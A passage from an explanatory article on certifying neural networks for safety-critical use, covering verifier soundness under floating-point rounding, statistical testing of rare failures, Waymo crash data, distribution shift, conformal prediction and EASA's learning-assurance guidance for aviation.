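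Doing the proof at higher precision doesn't help, because the proof still isn't about the computation the deployed network performs. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary, and they argue that such soundness requires much more computation.

For a small network, a safety margin may be enough to cover rounding errors. When a computer adds m numbers in single precision, in any order, the rounding error is at most about (m − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 50 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, that is about 0.0003. If the verifier proves that the right advisory wins by more than the total error, it also wins on the real hardware. The same calculation would also flag the trigger above, whose terms add up to over 33 million, for a possible error of about 4. But each layer passes its errors on to the next, so for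 a deep network the error bound may be larger than any margin the verifier can prove.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because it lets developers bound the rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent paper on certifying the floating-point computation itself.

Rounding has also caused problems in judging the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the network software, and only an exact violation could overturn a proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems.

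### Trusting the verifier

A verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer marked incorrect in 2026, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Some of these answers were counterexamples that failed the check rather than false proofs.

False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers notice one only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the overall winner proved 123. Nobody refuted any of ACT's proofs, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

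One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks that encode logical conditions much as the construction above does, and half of them have a solution. Four tools got all 100 right. A second benchmark, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN made its one error on this benchmark.

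The more thorough remedy is for the verifier to supply a proof that a simpler program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how the verifier Marabou does this. In the two-unit example, y = x where x is positive, so y ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ 1 would together give 1.5 ≤ 1, a contradiction. For each piece of X, the verifier records which inequalities to add and with what weights, and the checker only has to do the sums. Isac and others built such a checker, and Desmartin and others then built one that uses exact arithmetic and proved it correct. This removes the need to trust Marabou, but the proof is still about real numbers.

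### What should a camera network satisfy?

Engineers can write rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. If one existed, a programmer could use it to detect pedestrians without a network.

Local robustness avoids this difficulty by relying on a person's label for one photograph and assuming that the label stays correct under tiny changes. The property is precise but covers very little, because a photograph of a different pedestrian, or of the same one a moment later, lies far outside the set of images in the proof. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, is more realistic because it uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The competition's winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths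 of a degree.

Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, object that a verdict of "robust" or "not robust" treats all errors alike. They propose grouping labels by how dangerous it is to confuse them. Suppose a traffic-sign network's score for "yield" lies between 2 and 4, its score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3, and every other score is below 1. Because the first two ranges overlap, the verifier can't determine which sign will score higher, but it can prove that the network will choose one of the two, and a car could respond to both by slowing down. Marzari and colleagues accept that deciding which errors are tolerable depends on the analyst's judgement.

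Another approach is to state the requirement in terms of the physical situation instead of the image. Komendantskaya gives a simplified example of a car closing on another at speed v, with a gap p between them. If it brakes with deceleration B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to match the other car's speed, which is 25 metres for v = 20 metres per second and B = 8 metres per second squared. The overall proof has three steps:

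1. The network commands braking of at least B whenever its inputs represent a gap larger than v²/(2B).
2. The same is true in metres and seconds, after the conversions between physical units and the scaled numbers that the network uses.
3. A car that brakes in this way never hits the one in front.

A neural network verifier handles the first step, and a prover for equations of motion can handle the third. The second step is easy to overlook, but a mistake in its scaling would make the other two proofs irrelevant.

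This network receives the gap and the speed directly. If it had only a camera, the proof would also need a model of how the situation determines the image. Verification researchers use a generator for this, a second network trained to produce a realistic image from a physical state and a few extra numbers that represent things like lighting. Joining the generator to the camera network gives one larger network with few inputs, which the verifier can treat like any other. The taxiing controller in the table works this way. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the aircraft's heading, and two numbers for the appearance of the scene.

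The cGAN competition benchmark applies the idea to perception. The generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and the second network must estimate that distance to within a small tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The counterexamples don't show which network is at fault, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

A proof with a generator assumes that, for every physical state and every real environment, the generator can produce an image within ε of what the camera would see. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. Under it, for each of N randomly drawn starting states, they try to prove that the controller stays safe over a fixed number of time steps, for every image the generator can produce and every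 change of up to ε. If the proof succeeds for a share s of these states, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that a new starting state is safe is at least s minus the margin that the finite-family bound gives for a single function. With N = 10,000, δ = 1% and every proof successful, this lower bound is 98.4%. The guarantee is worst-case over the appearance of the scene and average-case over the starting state. Ma and colleagues applied the method to simulated aircraft landings and to lane following, both in simulation and with a small physical car.

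The assumption about the generator is the proof's weak point. Developers can compare the generator's images with photographs they have, but they can't check the assumption for every environment where the camera will be used. If the training photographs contained no low sun or worn lane markings, the generator may be unable to produce images of them, and the proof then doesn't cover a car driving in those conditions.

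## What can testing and statistics guarantee about rare failures and changed conditions?

Testing requires only a way to recognise a failure when one happens, not an image generator or a formal specification. Counting failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate if the test conditions match the conditions of use. Setting this limit for the worst failures is difficult because it takes so many tests.

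### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, developers need a run so long that a system with rate p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and so n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3/p

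A single failure during the run raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement exempts software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini find this unreasonable wherever engineers otherwise quantify risk. The limit is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating at that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

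*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, also 1993) analyzes a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help much, because the frequent faults show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli fitted this trend to one program and estimated that it would need 23 repairs, and that the last fault would take 340,000 years of testing to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular worry for neural networks because retraining can change every weight, so the old network's failure-free record isn't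 direct evidence about the new one.

ACAS Xu is an easier case because it matters only when another aircraft comes close. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 flying hours. A rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then allows one failure in 100,000 encounters, and showing that takes only about 300,000 failure-free encounters, which a computer can simulate. Butler and Finelli made the same point about systems that receive inputs rarely and run quickly. But the result applies only to the simulator's mix of encounters. If the simulator produces a dangerous geometry one-tenth as often as real traffic does, the network's failures in that geometry get one-tenth of the weight they should.

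### Why backups don't multiply

Engineers often get high reliability from unreliable parts by using several of them. For example, three networks might vote, each wrong on an input with probability p = 10⁻⁶. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together with probability about 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹². At one decision per second, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, it could be as high as about 1% per hour.

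Independent failure is a poor assumption for programs that solve the same problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

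Suppose all the errors of the three networks fall in the hardest 1% of inputs, where each network is wrong once in 10,000. Each still has an overall error rate of one in a million. But even if their errors within the hard inputs are independent, two or more fail together with probability 0.01 × 3 × 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times the earlier figure. Three ACAS Xu networks trained on the same table could easily behave like this, because all of them are less accurate where the advisory changes abruptly.

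Testing for a while without seeing a joint failure doesn't show that the versions fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though the true joint rate is roughly a thousand times what independence implies.

### Driverless miles

Cars have a less demanding target. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

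Real fleets have now driven distances that seemed impractical then. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published results for the miles it drove without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the total at 271.3 million miles and growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, reaching 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

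The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared crash rates for Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers had to judge which reported incidents an ordinary driver would have taken to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

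| Source | Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Español, data to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, data to March 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Waymo, data to March 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| TechSpot, from the IIHS study | Likely to reach the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

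This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the same areas. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The evidence also supports a reduction in serious injuries, although the counts are small. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, by June 2026. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 9 over the same distance, which would still be an 85% reduction.

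Clubic notes that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to analyse deaths separately. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one death, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was then struck by another vehicle. With even one death, whoever was at fault, 271.3 million miles are only enough to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below about 1.75 per 100 million miles. That limit is above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09, which included freeways and rural roads.

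Using the human average as the standard is also open to dispute. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object because the average includes distracted drivers and old cars, so much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that aggregate dashboards can understate unusual cases. The record covers whole vehicles, including their sensors, brakes and operating rules, across several software versions, so it doesn't give a failure rate for any one network inside them.

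### Adding prior evidence

Engineers rarely start from nothing. They know how they designed a system, and they may have proved some of its properties. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test record. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge, after t₀ failure-free hours, should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. A thousand good hours therefore justify only even odds of another thousand. A more confident observer, who starts with even odds of a billion failure-free hours, ends up after the same test with even odds of a billion and one thousand (using the simplest form of their prior). Almost all the confidence came from the prior belief.

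Such a belief is hard to state precisely. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and others set out in 2011, asks only for a partial belief and then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. Suppose engineers are confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and want to claim that it's at most a larger value p. The worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n failure-free miles, confidence in the claim is at least

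θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Let p be Kalra and Paddock's benchmark and ε a tenth of it. If we ignore the prior evidence, 95% confidence requires 275 million failure-free miles. Including that evidence reduces the requirement to 76 million miles if θ = 90%, but raises it to 300 million if θ = 50%. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and others applied this kind of reasoning to autonomous vehicles in 2020.

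Even with this method, the aviation target requires too much testing to be practical. With 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, reaching 95% confidence in 10⁻⁹ still takes about 830 million hours.

A proof can be more useful as prior evidence because it supports the belief that a network never fails in a certain way. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of this, with the remaining doubt covering bugs in the verifier, rounding errors and mistakes in the specification. After n failure-free encounters, the probability that the next one fails is at most

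(1 − θ) / (θ e n)

where e ≈ 2.718. For n = 10,000 that is about 4 in a million, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the observer with no prior knowledge. The engineers have to justify the 90%, however.

### Probabilistic robustness

A verifier asks whether any small change to an input can alter a network's answer. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews a less demanding question, which is how often random changes alter it. For an input x and noise of size at most γ, the measure is

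PR(x, γ) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)], where x′ is x with random noise added

Averaging this over the inputs the network receives in use gives a measure for the whole network. Zhao argues that this measure suits safety better than worst-case robustness when nobody is attacking the system, because the risk then only needs to stay below an acceptable level. It also works for networks too large to verify.

Under the zero-failure rule, simple sampling needs 3 billion noisy copies to confirm a failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Multi-level splitting can need far fewer. The program draws some noisy copies, keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the answer, generates new copies around those, and repeats. Each round reaches events ten times rarer, so nine rounds reach 10⁻⁹ with thousands or tens of thousands of copies. The result is an estimate, not a proved limit, and it can be badly wrong if failures occur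 in an isolated spot that the near misses don't lead to.

A failure that is rare under random noise may not be rare in use. Suppose an ACAS Xu network has five inputs with uniform noise on each, and it fails in a box one hundredth as wide as the noise range in every direction. Random noise hits that box once in 10¹⁰ tries on average, but a sensor with a constant error could put the inputs there repeatedly. A probabilistic robustness figure therefore depends on an accurate model of the disturbance, whereas a worst-case proof covers every disturbance up to the stated size.

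### When the conditions change

Waymo's good record on city streets did not guarantee that its driverless cars would handle closed freeway lanes correctly. Its safety comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, not freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway trips to fix how its cars handled construction sites, and in November California barred them from freeways. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, quotes the state's motor vehicle department as saying it did so because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury.

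Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, worked out what can carry over to new conditions. For a classifier h from a family F that chooses between two labels, let R_old(h) and R_new(h) be its error rates in the old and new conditions. Then

R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + D + λ

D is the most that the disagreement rate between two classifiers in F can change from the old conditions to the new ones. λ is the lowest value of R_old + R_new that a single classifier in F can reach.

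The proof compares h with the classifier h* that reaches λ. Whenever h is wrong in the new conditions, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree:

R_new(h) ≤ R_new(h*) + Pr_new[h ≠ h*] ≤ R_new(h*) + Pr_old[h ≠ h*] + D

In the old conditions, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so Pr_old[h ≠ h*] is at most R_old(h) + R_old(h*). Substituting this sum for Pr_old[h ≠ h*] gives the bound.

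Developers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, such as camera footage from a new city, because it depends only on what classifiers answer, not on whether those answers are right. Estimating λ requires labels from the new conditions. Suppose a certain view of an empty lane always meant "open" in the old data but means "closed" 30% of the time in the new data. If the images look the same, D is zero but λ is 30% on these images, and developers couldn't detect the change from any amount of unlabelled footage.

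Even D is often too large to be useful. If F contains two networks that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night-time image, then D is 100% when conditions change from day to night, and the bound guarantees nothing. A large family of networks probably contains such a pair, whether or not the network in question works well at night.

Under the stronger assumption that the right answers stay the same and no kind of input becomes more than w times as common, the error rate grows by a factor of at most w. With w = 5, an error rate of 0.63% can rise to at most 3.15%. This bound covers changes in how often familiar situations occur, but not new situations, for which w is infinite.

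Part of the problem does not arise for ACAS Xu, because developers can use the lookup table to label encounters from a new traffic pattern and measure the network's error rate directly. That error rate does not show whether the table's own advice suits the new traffic.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Ordinary test data may not distinguish a network that will cope with new conditions from one that won't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed.

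The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Larger networks with much more pretraining averaged 55.5% on pixelated images, but their standard deviation was still 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical imaging, where networks that agreed on scans from familiar cameras diverged on a type of camera missing from the training data.

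The spread can be much wider in language tasks. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

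Later work supports both halves of the finding. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT from scratch and found that a measure of gender bias varied between them. In *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), Jordan concluded that repeated runs of standard image training hardly differ in true accuracy on the original distribution. Most of the variation in their test scores comes from the limited number of test images.

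Picking the seed with the best ordinary test score is a poor way to choose a robust network. Stress tests can distinguish the candidates, but only under the conditions someone thought to test. For ACAS Xu, a useful stress test would oversample close encounters and regions where the table's advice changes quickly, then compare several retrained networks on those cases.

### Conformal prediction

A network that can't always be right could still indicate when its answers are uncertain. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and others developed, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any network and requires no assumption about the shape of the data distribution.

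Suppose developers hold back 19 encounters from training. For each one, they record how far the network's score for the table's advisory is above the network's lowest score, which marks its first choice. This shortfall is zero when the network agrees with the table. They sort the 19 shortfalls and find that the 18th smallest is 0.3. In a new encounter, the network gives these scores:

| Clear of conflict | Weak left | Strong left | Weak right | Strong right |
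|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The prediction set contains every advisory within 0.3 of the lowest score, here weak left and strong left. Both are left turns, but the set leaves open how hard to turn.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new encounter is of the same kind as the other 19, its shortfall is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the table's advisory. In general, for n held-back examples and an allowed miss rate α, developers use the shortfall in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

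The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new encounters. The true coverage varies between sets of 19 examples, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, this falls to about 1 point.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Distribution shift and the feedback loop in a real encounter both break this condition. Developers can treat whole encounters as single examples, but they must record those encounters with the network in control. If they know exactly how the frequencies of inputs have changed, they can restore the guarantee by reweighting the examples.

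Sets that meet a coverage target on average can also fail consistently in one kind of encounter. If 5% of encounters are close and head-on, the sets could miss the right advisory in all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall by containing it in 94.7% of the others. Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021) that, for continuous inputs, no method can guarantee coverage at every input for every distribution without giving uselessly large sets.

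Developers can instead calibrate separately for each kind of encounter, if they have enough examples of each. If the allowed miss rate is α and they have fewer than 1/α − 1 examples, the position in the formula is beyond the end of the list, so the set has to include every advisory. A miss rate of one in a million for close head-on encounters therefore requires at least 999,999 examples of them.

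## What do aviation and other safety authorities ask for?

Proofs, bounds and test records help get an aircraft approved only if a regulator accepts them as evidence. Aviation authorities have a demanding process for approving software, but they designed it for programs that people write line by line.

### Why the usual software checks lose their force

Manufacturers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard. Engineers state what the software must do, break this down into detailed requirements, and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They test the code against the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't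 be there.

A program that runs an ACAS Xu network passes the structural coverage check too easily. The program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network's roughly 13,000 learned weights are its data. A single test encounter would normally run every line and complete the coverage, even if the weights were random.

Tracing also fails for requirements on the network's behavior. Engineers can trace "multiply the inputs by the weights" to a line of code, but they can't point to the weights that implement "never advise 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is close and on a collision course". In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe how a system that learns from data behaves.

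### Learning assurance

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, in which evidence about the data and the training process replaces much of the tracing of requirements to code. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera systems for aircraft, in two projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first report, from 2020, introduced generalisation bounds from learning theory as possible evidence for certification. The second project ended in May 2021, and its report, *CoDANN II*, covers how to detect inputs unlike the training data, monitor the network in flight, and combine it with conventional tracking software. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, the two projects together examined every step of what EASA calls the W-shaped process.

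Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. The W adds a second V for data and learning:

1. Developers define the operational design domain (ODD), collect data that cover it, and keep the test data separate.
2. They fix the architecture, the loss and the acceptable performance, then train the network and tune it on validation data.
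3. They check the trained network's accuracy on the test data, and its behaviour under noise and in adverse conditions. This is the middle peak of the W.
4. They convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
5. They check the converted network again, including whether the conversion changed any of its properties.
6. They confirm that the data and the checks were complete, and verify the whole system by traditional methods.

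EASA sets out detailed objectives for these steps in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024. It expects step 5 to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods, and warns that graphics processors, whose timing and order of operations can vary, need their own guidance. This addresses the gap between a proof about real numbers and the computation on the hardware, which Szász and colleagues exploited. EASA also won't accept networks that keep learning in service, so the evidence always concerns a fixed set of weights.

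In place of code coverage, EASA asks developers to evaluate the network on every pair of ODD parameters. Suppose developers divide each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into ten ranges. There are 100,000 combinations of all five, but about 120 well-chosen encounters can include every pair of ranges. These tests could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three inputs have particular values. But pairwise coverage, unlike code coverage, depends on the situations the aircraft will meet.

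### The generalisation objective

One of EASA's objectives comes straight from learning theory. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." As an example, EASA gives a bound based on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of functions can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of n examples,

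generalisation gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Standard versions of the bound have slightly larger constants. For a ReLU network, d is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers. That makes d about 91,000 for a yes-or-no network the size of an ACAS Xu network, and with 13 million random training examples the bound is about 20 percentage points. For an image network with 25 million weights, lowering the bound to 10 points would take about 18 billion images, even if d were no larger than the number of weights.

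EASA admits that generalization bounds for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data. It hopes for tighter bounds, and meanwhile allows developers to use bounds computed from test data. These don't depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set. In practice, a developer can therefore meet the objective with an ordinary statistical test, without any theory of deep learning.

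Under Objective LM-14, developers then check the anticipated bound on the test data. The check is useful when the bound came from the training data, because a test error far above it would reveal a false assumption. If developers computed the bound from the same test data, the measured error is below it by construction, and they would need a second test set for the check to be informative.

EASA also relies on classical theory when it asks developers to choose a model family complex enough to fit the task but not so complex that the result varies a lot between training sets. This advice can mislead because error sometimes falls again as models get larger, an effect called double descent.

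Both generalisation objectives are harder to meet in unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels. This is one reason EASA initially limits its guidance on unsupervised learning to items at low assurance levels. In aircraft design that means level D, for items whose failure would have only minor effects.

EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness in adverse conditions, but notes that they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". This description fits camera networks, where most proofs cover small changes to one image, but it understates what verifiers can do for ACAS Xu, where they have proved rules over whole regions of the input space.

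### What MLEAP found

EASA needed to know whether developers could meet these objectives, so it commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. The partners were LNE (a French testing laboratory), Airbus Protect, and Numalis (which makes verification software). Their conclusions don't bind EASA. Slides from the closing conference (EASA, 2024) give results for three aviation tasks.

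| Task | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech | At most 10% of words wrong | Airbus's model did very well on Airbus recordings but poorly on public ones |
| Finding damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 61.91% for dents, 41% for lightning strikes |
| Replacing the ACAS Xu lookup tables | 100% accuracy | Good, but below 100% |

The speech result is a case of distribution shift. The team suspected the model had overfitted. The possible causes they listed were the source of the recordings (a few French airports), the audio quality and the model's technology, which isn't deep learning.

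The damage detector mainly lacked data, and no generalisation bound can make up for having so little. One version of the dataset had 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, with three more lightning-strike images for testing. Even a perfect score on three independent test images would show, with 95% confidence, only that the accuracy is above 37%.

For ACAS Xu, the team used 45 networks and about 600 million possible inputs. "Clear of conflict" was over-represented among the table's advisories, so they tried giving the rarer advisories more weight and adding examples of them. Neither change clearly improved generalisation.

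*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, also tested 17 generalisation bounds. Bounds computed before training were vacuous for overparameterised networks. Bounds computed after training were tighter, but still too high to be useful for deep networks. Some of these were tight, but only for small networks with large amounts of data. *MLEAP* calls the results for deep networks inconclusive and recommends adding statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and an analysis of the remaining errors. It also warns that some norm-based measures rise as generalisation improves, which is consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements.

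The bounds therefore work best in cases like ACAS Xu, where developers need them least because they can test every input. There are about 600 million inputs, and a computer can run a small network on all of them in minutes. This gives the exact number of disagreements with the table and shows where they are, whereas a bound would give only an upper limit on their average frequency. A bound would be more useful for the damage detector, because its developers can't list every possible photograph, but the detector is too large and its dataset too small for the bound to be tight.

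EASA wants data to be both complete (covering the whole ODD) and representative (matching the distribution of inputs in use). These goals conflict. If one encounter in 2,000 is close and head-on, a representative set of 10,000 contains about five. Developers can add thousands more of these to make the set complete, but a generalisation bound computed from the enlarged set no longer applies to real traffic unless they correct for the change. The team reviewed more than 80 methods for judging datasets, tested about 20 of them, and found that none was sufficient by itself.

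They rated the stability objectives by the risk that each would be hard to meet. They rated the risk low for showing that the trained network is stable under ordinary noise, and medium for showing that it is robust in adverse conditions. The highest risk was for Objective LM-11, which concerns the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how much the trained network changes when the training data or random starting weights change. They found few scientific results on this kind of stability. Learning theory is also least useful here, because no theory gives a limit on how often two ACAS Xu networks trained from different seeds disagree.

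For one kind of dent, the team could remove up to 75% of the training images used for fine-tuning before accuracy began to fall. For another, accuracy stayed at about 0.1 until they had removed 55%, then rose suddenly and fell again. Experiments like these can reveal instability in a particular project, but a few retraining runs don't establish a limit on how another might turn out.

Formal verification gave an example of a local result. The team took a network that recognises craters in photographs and tried to prove that its answer survives small changes to every pixel. Their best method succeeded on 1,212 of 1,312 images for changes of one brightness level, but on only 157 for changes of two levels. They couldn't tell whether the network was that fragile or the method's bounds were too loose, which is the usual ambiguity when a verifier returns "unknown".

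### From guidance to rules

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance, although EASA can apply it to individual certification projects. In November 2025 EASA began to turn it into rules with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2, which makes decisions or acts under a person's oversight. An ACAS Xu network whose advice a pilot can accept or reject would probably count as Level 1.

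The specifications are generic. Unmanned Airspace reports that the consultation was to last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would add the framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*. EASA (2026) says the proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3, in which a person may be absent during the operation. The comment period closed on 12 August.

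According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, EASA now treats the operational design domain (ODD) as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can't trace an output to a rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions they had declared the system could handle. The post also says that if an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. That limit matters because a system can improve safety on average and still introduce a new kind of accident.

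In September 2026 EASA still presented both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals, and its list of recent work didn't include the second NPA. The objectives are also further developed than the methods for meeting them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use.

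Authorities can still approve individual designs through special conditions, which add requirements where existing rules don't cover a novel feature. For example, the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* says it is needed partly because the current specifications don't adequately cover explainability and the ethics-based assessment.

### Industry standards, cars and the AI Act

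An industry standard could supply some of the missing methods. A joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has been drafting one under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In March 2024, EASA said it would draw on this work to complete its list of acceptable methods.

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. This publicly available specification ranks below a full international standard and isn't law. It extends to AI both ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. The second kind of hazard is typical of neural networks, because a network that misreads a closed lane may have no fault in its hardware or code.

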